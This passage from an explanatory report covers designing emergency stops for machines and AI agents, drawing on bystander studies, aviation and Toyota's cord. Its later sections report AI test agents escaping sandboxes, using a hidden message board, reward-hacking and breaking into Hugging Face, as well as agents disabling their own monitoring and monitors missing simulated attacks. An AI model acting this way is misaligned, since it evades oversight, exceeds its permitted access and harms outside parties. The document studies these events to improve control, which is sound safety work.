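The smoke experiment can't show whether people also left the problem to one another, because they could see each other's reactions. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, removed that influence by putting each participant alone in a room, connected to the others by intercom. The participant then heard what seemed to be one of the others having an epileptic seizure. The first three columns below give the set-up and results. The last gives a calculation of how often the victim would get help if every bystander were real and decided independently.

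| Who could apparently hear the seizure | Reported it before the victim fell silent | Average time to report | Chance that at least one person would |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant alone | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| The participant and one other | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| The participant and four others | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

Each person was much less likely to act when there seemed to be more bystanders, but the victim's chance of getting help hardly changed. Splitting responsibility among strangers therefore seems less dangerous than letting them watch one another do nothing. Splitting it among staff matters more, because an organisation often relies on one particular person, who may assume that a colleague has already called.

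Naming that person helps. In a study of about 400 online chat groups (Markey 2000, described in CNM), requests for help addressed to one person by name got an answer in about 37 seconds, compared with 51 when the request went to everyone. The request was trivial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an emergency. Still, it is easy to train staff to point at someone and say "you, press the red button".

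People also hold back because they might look foolish if nothing is wrong. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* calls this audience inhibition and lists it beside diffusion of responsibility. A needless stop is a little embarrassing even where the law excuses honest mistakes. A sign saying that anyone may press the button if in doubt helps a nervous person justify the stop afterwards.

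In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, roughly a fall from 50% of people helping to 36%. The reduction was smaller when people thought the situation was dangerous. The researchers attribute this to people recognising such emergencies faster and more clearly.

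An earlier experiment by Fischer shows how large the difference can be. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

This is more encouraging for escalators and trains, where people can often see the danger, than for a pressure reading or an AI agent's log, where a disaster can look like a routine event.

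### Why help is common on film

In *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 surveillance clips of real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. Much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the laboratory work comes from what the researchers counted.

The laboratory studies mostly measure whether a particular person helps, whereas Philpot and colleagues measured whether anybody did. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four (23%) intervened. Most people did nothing, much as the experiments predict, but the victim usually got help anyway. Each additional bystander raised the odds of help by about 10%.

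The emergencies also differed. A fight is easier to recognise than smoke from a vent. In many experiments the other bystanders were actors told to stay passive, whereas in the filmed emergencies one person stepping in can encourage others to do the same.

The measured rate of intervention also depends on how incidents are recorded. Philpot and colleagues cite earlier studies based on police files, one of which found that bystanders intervened in 11% of cases and another in 74%. Observers in bars recorded calming interventions in 26% to 40% of assaults. Film captures small gestures that a police report leaves out, but these clips had no sound, so they missed anyone who only shouted. The clips also came from city-centre nightlife districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking.

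The biggest problem with applying Philpot and colleagues' findings to an emergency stop is their definition of helping. They counted calming gestures, standing between the fighters, pulling an aggressor away and giving practical help to an injured victim. By that last measure, the two riders who briefly pulled at the trapped man at Davis would count as helpers, although the escalator kept running. The 90.9% is an estimate of how often somebody tries to help, and a designer shouldn't use it to predict how often somebody will press a button.

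None of these studies tests whether people can find a control, because the helpers needed only their hands, their voices or a door. The best evidence on that step still comes from the drivers who kept tapping an ignition button that they had to hold down.

People may also freeze. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) argue that the presence of other bystanders increases personal distress, and that inaction is then a reflex that depends partly on personality. If they are right, some people fail to act without deciding to, and explaining their responsibilities to them will do little. Practising one simple movement until it is automatic seems more promising, though they propose a theory and do not test this remedy.

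### Why trained pilots continue a bad approach

Pilots have most of the advantages that bystanders lack. An airliner's approach is unstable if, below a set height, its speed, rate of descent or position is outside fixed limits. Airline policy then requires a go-around, in which the crew abandon the landing, climb away and try again. The pilots can see the problem on their instruments, have a rule to follow and have the controls at hand.

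Pilots seldom abandon a landing and go around when their approach is unstable. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) states that about 4% of approaches are unstable and only about 3% of those end in a go-around. At those rates, pilots would make about 400 unstable approaches in every 10,000, going around on about 12 and continuing the other 388.

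Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, surveyed pilots and managers to find out why pilots continue landing approaches that the rule requires them to abandon. Pilots had little awareness of the risks of continuing and thought the limits were unrealistic for everyday flying. Managers also saw little risk and rarely followed up when crews broke the rule. The industry as a whole had come to accept these violations. The failure therefore comes late, when a pilot who knows the rule decides that the approach is good enough to continue.

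Some of those decisions may be right. The crews surveyed reported that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis accept that a crew should go around only when landing is the riskier choice. They also found that the Foundation's own guidelines might encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk. The 97% counts every time a crew broke the rules, so the rate at which crews should have gone around but didn't is lower by an unknown amount.

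One of their headline claims, that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, is also too strong. They appear to have multiplied 65%, the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing, by 83%, the share of runway excursions (aircraft running off the runway) that a go-around could have avoided. But not every approach or landing accident is a runway excursion, so the 83% doesn't apply to all of them.

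Newer data still suggest that continuing is dangerous. The British Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026) estimates from 2024 and 2025 data that it makes an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. The regulator calls the practice "insidious" because most continued approaches end in an ordinary landing, which crews can mistake for proof that they had enough margin. If continuing led to an adverse event 1% of the time, a pilot who did it 50 times would have a 61% chance of never seeing one. According to AINonline's *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), incident reports and airlines' own data show that the problem is getting worse.

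Blajev and Curtis think automatic warnings of an unstable approach could be the most effective remedy, since they leave less to the judgement of a pilot who wants to land. They also recommend that airlines set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. The worsening trend in the British data is a reason to test these recommendations before relying on them. Crews could meet a target by recording fewer approaches as unstable, but an airline can prevent this by taking the figures from flight recorders.

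### Toyota's cord

Workers on Toyota's assembly lines stop the line far more often than pilots abandon a landing. Anyone who sees a defect or falls behind can pull a cord that hangs along the line. This lights a sign and calls a team leader, but the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of its work station. It stops there unless the leader has solved the problem and pulled the cord again.

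Because of this veto window, a needless pull does so little harm that a worker can reasonably pull on a faint suspicion. The leader's job is to come and help, so the worker sees a response within seconds, unlike the passengers at Holland Park.

Figures for how often workers pull the cord do not agree. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant gives nearly a dozen pulls per worker per shift, of which about one stopped the line. A popular comparison gives 2,000 pulls a week at the same plant and two a week at a Ford truck factory. With 300 workers on the line, a dozen pulls each would come to 3,600 in a single shift, so the 2,000 figure must come from a different period or count something else, such as actual stops.

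Mishina's figure also implies that stops were very short. If 300 workers each stopped the line once in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, it would stop every 90 seconds on average, and the plant could build few cars unless most stops lasted only a few seconds. His numbers are more than 30 years old and come from one factory, but they fit the way the cord works. The Ford comparison, usually cited as proof that workers there feared blame, is weaker evidence, because a plant with fewer defects or a cord that halts the line at once would also record fewer pulls.

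Frequency probably matters in itself, because a worker who pulls the cord every day practises the last two steps hundreds of times a year. At the rates above, a pilot who flies 200 approaches a year would go around from an unstable one about once every four years. Most emergency stops are used rarely, like the go-around. A designer can sometimes give people more practice by using the same control for small and serious problems.

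The cord is a poor model where even a short halt is dangerous. A chemical plant, for example, should not encourage operators to interrupt a reaction a dozen times a shift. It can still copy the first stage, in which pulling the cord summons an expert and changes nothing else.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

When a machine gives the instructions in an emergency, people judging the danger must also judge whether the machine is wrong. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided people to a meeting room, performing badly on the way for half of them. Smoke then filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit. All 26 participants, including those who had just seen it perform badly, followed the robot instead of leaving the way they had come in.

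With 26 out of 26, the true share is probably at least 87% for people and conditions like these. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. They may have trusted the university more than the robot, since few people expect researchers to put them in danger. But visitors to a factory or hospital will make much the same assumption about the equipment there.

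Faulty AI advice can also mislead experts. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. One group got sound advice on every case. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Average diagnostic scores were 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, even though all the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered checking its output.

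The study shows that bad AI advice could still mislead the doctors after their training. It can't show how much, because there was no group without AI. Some of the 12-point difference may come from the extra help the first group had. The study also used GPT-4o, which is well behind current models.

Better models do not necessarily make supervision easier. Perez notes that vigilance decays when people monitor a process that rarely needs them. Suppose a supervisor reviews 20 tasks a day. If the system makes a serious error in one task in 20, the supervisor encounters one a day on average. If it improves to one in 2,000, the supervisor encounters one every 100 working days and gets little practice in spotting them. The overall risk still falls unless the chance of missing an error rises a hundredfold, which is impossible if the supervisor was already missing more than 1% of errors. But a reviewer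 should not assume that the supervisor still catches the same share of errors.

Data on people who interrupt AI agents are more encouraging. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. Experienced users let it act without asking for approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

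These users seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed, much as Toyota's workers do with the cord. Interrupting a programming agent takes little effort, and they do it often enough to stay practised. However, most interruptions are presumably corrections rather than emergency stops. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions the users failed to interrupt, and people who keep using the product may differ from those who gave up.

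### How often people stop harmful AI

Perez's study of AI incidents is the broadest attempt to count missed stops. Perez had two language models from rival companies separately record what had stopped each system and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez then settled their disagreements, mostly by rules fixed in advance.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
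| No stop, although one was available | 340 |
| No stop, because the legal authority was missing | 506 |
| No stop, because the technology was missing | 126 |

The last three rows add up to the 972 incidents without a stop. Perez found no incident in which stopping was impossible even in principle. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. The rest came from regulators, courts, companies withdrawing a product, and providers cutting off access.

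The 340 cases are closest to the subject of this section, but they include more than unused switches. A stop counted as available if somebody could have pressed a switch or used a legal power, so some cases involve regulators who could have acted and did not. The category also doesn't show at which step people failed. Some may never have noticed the harm, while others may have known about it and preferred to keep the product running.

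The boundary between the categories is also blurred. Before Perez resolved the differences, the two models agreed on feasibility in only 60% of the 1,213 incidents, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed on about 485 incidents, more than the 340 in question. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen for being difficult or serious, and changed five, so agreement between the models doesn't guarantee accuracy.

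The finding that most incidents had no stop is firmer. The models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of cases, and Perez estimates that settling the disputed cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to 86%. Stops were more common for more autonomous systems, occurring in 18% of incidents with ordinary tools, 23% with systems that assist a human decision and 32% with agents. Perez warns that the classification by autonomy is among the least reliable in the study.

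A database of harms also records few needless stops. If a nervous manager shuts down a properly working system for a week, probably nobody will report it as an AI incident. The study can support a case for making stops easier to use, but it can't show how easy they should be. An organisation has to test its own design to find that out.

### Testing a design

An announced drill tests only the last two steps. If staff know that an alarm will sound at ten o'clock, they don't have to notice the emergency, interpret it or get permission to act. Announced drills are good for teaching people where the control is, but finding out whether they will use it takes an unannounced drill. That drill starts with the evidence a real emergency would produce, such as an odd pressure reading or a colleague who stops answering.

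A surprise drill can hurt people, so an observer who knows about it should be able to end it at once, and the control should not stop a loaded machine violently. An operator should not stage a fire among the public to test a public control. It is safer to recruit volunteers to a closed station for some other task, such as the questionnaire Latané and Darley used, and explain the real purpose afterwards.

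The observer should record how far each person gets:

| Step | What to record | What to change if people fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time until someone looks at or mentions the danger | Sensors, alarm volume, the position of displays |
| Interpret | What they think is happening, asked afterwards | A second measurement, fewer harmless alarms |
| Feel entitled | Whether they ask permission or wait for someone | Signs, a named person to act first, protection for honest mistakes |
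| Find the control | Where they look and what they try first | Position, colour, label |
| Use it | Failed attempts and time until the machine is safe | The barrier, the movement required, practice |

The main result is the share of drills in which somebody stops the machine within the time limit, which the designer has set based on how quickly the harm would occur. Results should be counted by group for a public control, since only one person needs to stop the machine, and by person for a control room that relies on one operator.

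Average response times can mislead because they leave out people who never act. Suppose that in drills with 20 people, 12 stop the machine in 10 seconds and eight never stop it. The average recorded time is 10 seconds, but only 60% of people stopped the machine. A report should therefore give the percentage of all participants who had stopped it within 10, 30 and 60 seconds.

A few drills can be enough to reveal a bad design, but not to show that the miss rate is low. With two misses in 20 drills, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 5% takes 59 drills with no misses. Each drill needs a different crew, because people who have been through one will expect the next. An organisation with many sites or shifts can run the drill once with each crew and combine the results.

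Drills that contain only emergencies reward people for stopping everything. Some drills should therefore present a harmless event that looks slightly alarming, such as a burst of steam or a brief loss of signal. The operator should also log every needless stop in normal use and record whether it was an accident, an honest mistake or misuse. It should then divide each count by the hours of operation or the number of passengers, so that a busy site does not look worse than a quiet one.

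Comparing designs requires both kinds of result. Suppose a new label raises the share of drills with a timely stop from 70% to 90%, but needless stops rise from two a year to ten. At the invented site from earlier, with one emergency a decade and a loss of 10 million dollars from a missed stop, the label prevents 200,000 dollars of harm a year on average. It is worth having if each of the eight extra needless stops costs less than 25,000 dollars.

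The same method works for people who supervise AI. Airports already test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A company could similarly plant harmless errors in an agent's work, using dummy files and accounts, and count how many the supervisor stops in time. If the supervisor stops seven of ten tasks with planted errors and nine of 90 other tasks, the catch rate is 70% and the needless-stop rate is 10%. The total of 16 stops would be useless on its own, because someone who stopped tasks at random could also reach it. Planted errors also give the supervisor regular practice, but if they all look alike, the supervisor may learn to spot the tests and still miss a real fault.

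## Building emergency stops for AI agents

A supervisor who spots an error in an agent's work needs a way to stop the whole agent, which may be running on several computers. The agent works in a loop. Its model requests an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model before the next request. People can break this loop at several points, and what keeps running depends on where they break it.

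### Six places to halt an agent

An AI system that runs on many computers has no single plug to pull, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out. The table lists six places where someone can interrupt such a system.

| Where | Who controls it | What keeps running | What the halt can't undo, or may destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer, who can withdraw it | Copies held by others, and programs that switch to another model | Actions already taken on its output |
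| Tool connections | The firm using the agent, and the outside services that accept its credentials | The model, and any jobs the services have already accepted | Sent messages, completed payments, goods on their way |
| The server running the agent's program | The firm, or the cloud company it rents from | Programs the agent started elsewhere, and scheduled payments | Half-finished changes, such as an order paid for but not recorded |
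| The servers running the model | The developer or a cloud company | Any program that needs no more output from the model | Answers in progress, perhaps for other customers too |
| The chips | The data centre's owner | Chips elsewhere, and all outside services | Work since the last saved copy |
| The power supply | The data centre's operator and the electricity company | Other sites, and anything on batteries or generators | Unsaved records, including the log of what the agent did |

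Halting an agent at any of these places does not recall emails or payments it has already sent. A firm can reduce this problem by holding outgoing messages and orders for a few minutes, so that a stop can still block them.

The tool connections are usually the best place to start because they are closest to the harm. However many copies of an agent exist, none can pay a supplier if the bank refuses their credentials. But this works only if the firm knows about every credential the agent holds. Some services check a credential only at the start of a session, so a cancelled one may keep working until the session ends. The firm should test this by cancelling a credential mid-session and then trying to use it.

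Withdrawing the model is much less selective because it affects every customer, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June did. Operators can be more selective at the servers running the model if they can tell which job each request belongs to. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would let advanced chips run only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios. That could halt a system whose owner refused to cooperate, but engineers would first have to harden the licensing technology against tampering, and countries would have to agree to require it. Cutting the power is a last resort because it also stops unrelated work and may erase the evidence needed to find the fault.

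Some AI systems have resisted interruption or weakened the monitoring that interruption depends on, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports. An emergency stop must therefore sit where the agent cannot alter it. Asking the model to stop is fine for everyday corrections but not for emergencies.

### A purchasing agent that orders too much

Suppose 500 employees of a company buy supplies through an AI agent, which places 250 orders an hour. One morning a supplier starts listing its goods in boxes of ten instead of singly, and the agent begins ordering ten times too much. One order in ten goes to that supplier, so the agent places 25 wrong orders an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. After returns and refunds, each costs the company 1,000 dollars. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

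Commercial products already offer several levels of stop. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. The purchasing company could use three levels:

| | Pause one task | Suspend the credentials | Halt the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may act | The employee who started the task, or a colleague who can see it | Any one member of the purchasing staff; a spending limit also does it automatically | The security manager on call, or either of two deputies |
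| Barrier | None; one click | A login | A login and a code from a second device |
| Time limit | 5 seconds after the click | 5 minutes after a second report | 10 minutes after evidence that suspension is not enough |
| Safe state | The order is an unsent draft | No orders or payments go out; agents can still read and draft | All the agents' programs have stopped, with their logs and unfinished orders saved |
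| Fallback | The employee finishes the order by hand | A weaker model drafts orders, and purchasing staff check and send them | Staff telephone urgent orders to suppliers |
| Restart test | The employee checks the supplier, quantity and price | 300 test orders without an error | The same test, a confirmed cause, two people's approval and a day's trial with 10 users |

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent for four monitors, sees an order for 40, and pauses the task. A needless pause wastes about $5 of the employee's time, while a wrong order costs $1,000, so pausing is worthwhile if there is at least a 0.5% chance that the order is wrong. It would therefore be a mistake to make pausing a single task any harder. But pausing one task doesn't protect the other 499 employees, so each pause should also send a report to the purchasing staff.

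When a second report arrives from another department, the purchasing staff should suspend the agent's credentials before investigating. Delaying everyone's orders costs 500 dollars an hour, while a real fault costs 25,000 an hour. Suspension is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a real fault is above about 2%, and two unrelated reports in one morning put it well above that. If the fault is real, investigating for half an hour with the agent still running would cost 12,500 dollars, compared with 250 for a needless suspension of the same length.

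A spending limit works even when nobody is watching, but it has to be narrow. Suppose a normal order costs 400 dollars and the company usually spends 100,000 dollars an hour, which the fault raises to 190,000. A company-wide limit of 150,000 an hour would trip after about 47 minutes and 20 wrong orders. Spending with the one supplier involved rises tenfold, from 10,000 an hour to 100,000, so a limit of 20,000 an hour on that supplier would trip after 12 minutes and about five wrong orders.

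Halting the fleet makes sense only if suspension would not prevent all the harm. For example, engineers might discover that agents are still making payments with a credential nobody had listed. Employees also use the agent to track deliveries and settle invoices, so a fleet halt costs 10,000 dollars an hour, which is 9,500 more than suspension. If the unlisted credential could do a million dollars of harm within the hour, halting is worthwhile when the probability of that harm is above about 0.95%. One manager can make that decision alone, since authentication keeps out impostors and waiting for a second approval could take most of the ten minutes. As in a category 1 stop, the programs should get a few seconds to save their work before the servers cut them off, whether or not they have finished.

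The restart test uses 300 orders because 299 without an error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% go wrong. Fifty would almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one order in ten, but could miss a rarer one introduced by the repair. The test should use dummy accounts. It should also use the supplier's current catalogue, because the agent will pass a replay of last week's orders against last week's catalogue even if nobody has fixed the fault.

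A three-hour suspension also leaves 750 orders waiting, and such a backlog can cause trouble when the suspension ends. In an incident described in an OpenAI status report, a protective mechanism paused some of the scheduling that assigns computers to models. Automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information, and when the pause ended, all the changes ran at once. This took many model servers out of service together and disrupted several models for about 30 minutes. The purchasing company should therefore release the orders in small batches and recheck each one, since prices may have changed and some employees will have bought the goods by telephone.

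### Making a needless stop cheaper

A reversible pause lowers *S*, the cost of a needless stop, because the work can resume where it left off. A fallback lowers it further by letting some of the work continue. In the example, suspending the credentials costs 500 dollars an hour if every order waits. If a weaker model and the purchasing staff can get half the orders out on time, the cost falls to about 250 dollars an hour, and the probability needed to justify suspension falls from 2% to 1%.

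Anthropic has used a weaker model this way in a public release. According to Perez, the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, programs that sort requests by topic, which diverted requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. A student whose harmless chemistry question was diverted got a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Because users lose little when a request is diverted by mistake, the classifiers can divert requests on fairly weak evidence.

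The fallback that takes over when an AI agent is stopped must not share the fault that caused the stop. Suppose a purchasing agent orders ten times too much because the catalogue it reads has changed. A weaker model that reads the same catalogue would make the same error, so the purchasing staff check the orders it drafts. A model from another developer protects against a defect in the first model, but not against an error in the catalogue or in the program that both models use.

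A person can sometimes correct an agent without ending its task. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes such interventions from emergency stops because the system can carry on afterwards. In one example, an AI component decides to reorder goods, and a person can change the quantity or timing before the order goes ahead. In another, a driver halts a self-parking car while a group of preschoolers walks past, and the car then finishes parking.

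Herrmann wants every intervention to end automatically after a set time or event, so nobody can forget to switch the system back. That suits the parking car, since the danger ends once the children have passed. It would be dangerous for the purchasing agent, because the catalogue will still be wrong when the timer runs out. A pause for a suspected fault should last until somebody has checked the cause, just as a pressed emergency stop button stays in until a person resets it.

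Pausing an agent does not stop harm that no longer depends on it, such as harm from a payment it has already scheduled or a password it has already published. A pause is also not enough if other agents can continue the same work, or if the cause of the harm will still be there when work resumes. OpenAI ran into the last two problems in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated computer environments meant to keep the agents off the internet. In July, agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding solutions to their test problems.

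OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents in a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that decision. The staff could have stopped the activity but misjudged how serious it was, which is hard to judge in a test where agents are supposed to attack software.

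On 5 July, after the agents' activity had disabled a shared software service, OpenAI took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. It rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet through a different weakness. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

The halt in early July failed because OpenAI repaired the service but left the agents' behaviour unchanged. The leaders handling the incident did not yet understand what the message board meant, so they had no reason to include it in a restart test. They could have first run a few of the same agents under close watch in the rebuilt environment, with no physical connection to the outside, to see whether the agents looked for another way out. This might not have revealed the new weakness, but it would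 have tested the behaviour that caused the trouble.

Pausing a single agent would have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because another agent could read its messages and pick up where it had left off. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had found ways to communicate, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion from its own side without knowing where it came from. It announced the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and four days before OpenAI linked that activity to the attack. The owner of an outside service may therefore be the first able to stop somebody else's agent, and needs a way to reach the agent's owner quickly.

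A simpler automatic stop, such as a limit on the time or computing power spent on each problem, might also have helped. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 problems had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the problems discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they tried. A limit would have ended many of these attempts early. If it stops an agent that could have solved the problem, the researchers lose only one test result. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, which is useful but, unlike a limit, depends on the model's behaviour.

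After the attack, OpenAI imposed a much stronger halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also restricted access to the model mainly responsible and paused one type of training for two weeks. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold. This staged restart resembles the one in the purchasing example, but it was far more expensive.

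### The 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rule for responding to alerts about its agents. Automated monitors examine the agents' actions and, where available, their written reasoning. If a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

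OpenAI's rule is less strict than short summaries suggest. Its wording is "expected to", not "must", and it covers only the most severe alerts. The 30 minutes start when the page goes out, and OpenAI has a separate target of 30 minutes for sending an alert after its monitoring picks up concerning activity. An agent could therefore run for an hour after the activity is detected without anyone missing a target.

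The rule's main strength is that it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. On 27 June, staff let the test run even though they had confirmed that the suspicious activity was real. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause because they could not have called the alert false. This assumes the alert would have been classed among the most severe, which is uncertain because a hacking test is partly meant to produce unusual network activity.

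The rule's main weakness in August was that the agent continued if nobody answered a page. OpenAI was still building a system to end tests automatically when staff did not respond. That system would turn the rule into a veto window, because the test would stop unless staff intervened. OpenAI said it was clarifying who could stop a run and who could approve a restart. The page should name one person who can stop the run, because three teams may each wait for the others to act.

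In the first public test of the new arrangements, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). The two targets together allow only one hour. Stan's report is dated 26 September and appears to concern an incident that a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), dates to 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent, and the company then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

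An operator can't tell from the total of two and a half hours which step was slow, so it should record separately when the harmful activity began, when the monitor flagged it, when the page went out, when somebody decided to stop the agent and when the agent actually halted. It should then improve the monitoring if the alert came late, or the switch if the agent was slow to halt after a prompt decision.

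### Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for tracking and stopping the models in its research. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, links the system's introduction to an alert that failed to trigger the expected stop.

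The Chinese report *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (凤凰网, 2026) explains how OpenAI's emergency stop works. A monitor or a person marks a job as stopped. The next time the job asks a model for output, the servers running the model check the job's status and refuse the request. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the servers keep a temporary copy of each job's permission, and OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. Because the check runs on the model's servers, each research program doesn't need a working stop of its own.

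Refusing output does not by itself end a program the agent has already started on another machine. A complete stop would also revoke the job's credentials and shut down its sandbox.

If Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the research jobs it covers until it works again. Like the spring that closes a reactor's feed valve, this design ensures that a failure causes a stop. It suits research, where an outage mostly delays experiments, but would be a poor choice for a model that a hospital relies on during surgery. OpenAI's services for customers have separate emergency tools. By November, Control Room covered all research on the company's most advanced models, and OpenAI was extending it to other research.

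Perez wrote in October that no leading developer's published safety framework provided for halting a model already running. Control Room partly fills that gap in practice, though an internal system is easier to change or drop than a published commitment.

### Harms that take less than half an hour

Agents can do a lot in thirty minutes. OpenAI's log for 26 May records agents writing their first file to an outside platform at 20:04. By 20:54 they were using their own program on that platform to relay requests to the web. If the monitoring had flagged the first file immediately and staff had taken the full hour to pause the agents, the pause would have come ten minutes too late to prevent the relaying.

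A faster switch would barely shorten the total time needed to stop an agent. If the alert and the decision each take 30 minutes, the 35 seconds the switch takes are less than 1% of the total. Pausing the agent automatically while staff investigate would save up to half an hour.

Whether to pause an agent before investigating an alert depends on how often alerts are real. Suppose a half-hour pause costs 500 dollars in lost research, and a real attack does 200,000 dollars of harm in that time. Pausing first is cheaper if more than one alert in 400 is real. For an agent that could do ten million dollars of harm in half an hour, the threshold falls to one in 20,000.

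According to 凤凰网's account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI's system now automatically pauses a job and notifies the security team when monitoring finds that a model has broken through its restrictions and reached the live internet. This is a good first use of automatic pauses because a model in a sealed sandbox has no legitimate reason to be online, so few of these alerts should be false.

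An automatic pause can only respond to what the monitor detects. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks by an AI. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 in only some runs, and 20 never, so its average catch rate per run was between 23% and 47%. The attacks were specially designed, and the test accompanied Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Even so, the results are a reason to keep limits on spending, time and network access that work without a monitor.

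OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but an attack is easier to detect once engineers have studied it. The September incident is a fairer test, and the monitoring did raise the alarm then. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

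### Floods of false alarms

False alarms were rare in the only figures OpenAI seems to have published. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that the company's monitor examined tens of millions of runs by its internal programming agents over five months. The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. If the 30-minute rule had applied to the highest level during those months, no alert would have triggered it.

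The rate could be much higher now, because OpenAI has since extended monitoring to training and testing with tools, including tests in which the agents are supposed to behave like hackers. The absence of severe alerts is also less reassuring than it looks, because there would also be none if the monitor missed the attacks.

If OpenAI applied a pause-first rule to moderate alerts as well, a thousand alerts in five months would mean about 2,400 pauses a year. At 500 dollars each, they would cost 1.2 million dollars a year. With 200,000 dollars at stake each time, the rule would pay for itself only if at least six alerts a year were real. If the system instead held back only the agent's outgoing messages and network connections, at 50 dollars a time, one real alert every 20 months would be enough. OpenAI is working towards graded responses of this kind, with automatic shutdown for the most serious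 cases.

If a faulty update makes the monitor flag 500 jobs within an hour, responders cannot check them all in 30 minutes, so the rule would require them to pause nearly all of them. This is safer than letting dangerous jobs run, but it puts pressure on staff to dismiss alerts in bulk. Checking a sample does not justify doing so, because even if 20 randomly chosen alerts all prove false, as many as 14% of the rest could still be real. Staff can reasonably restart the 20 jobs they have checked, then release others in groups once they have found the fault in the monitor and run the corrected version over the same records.

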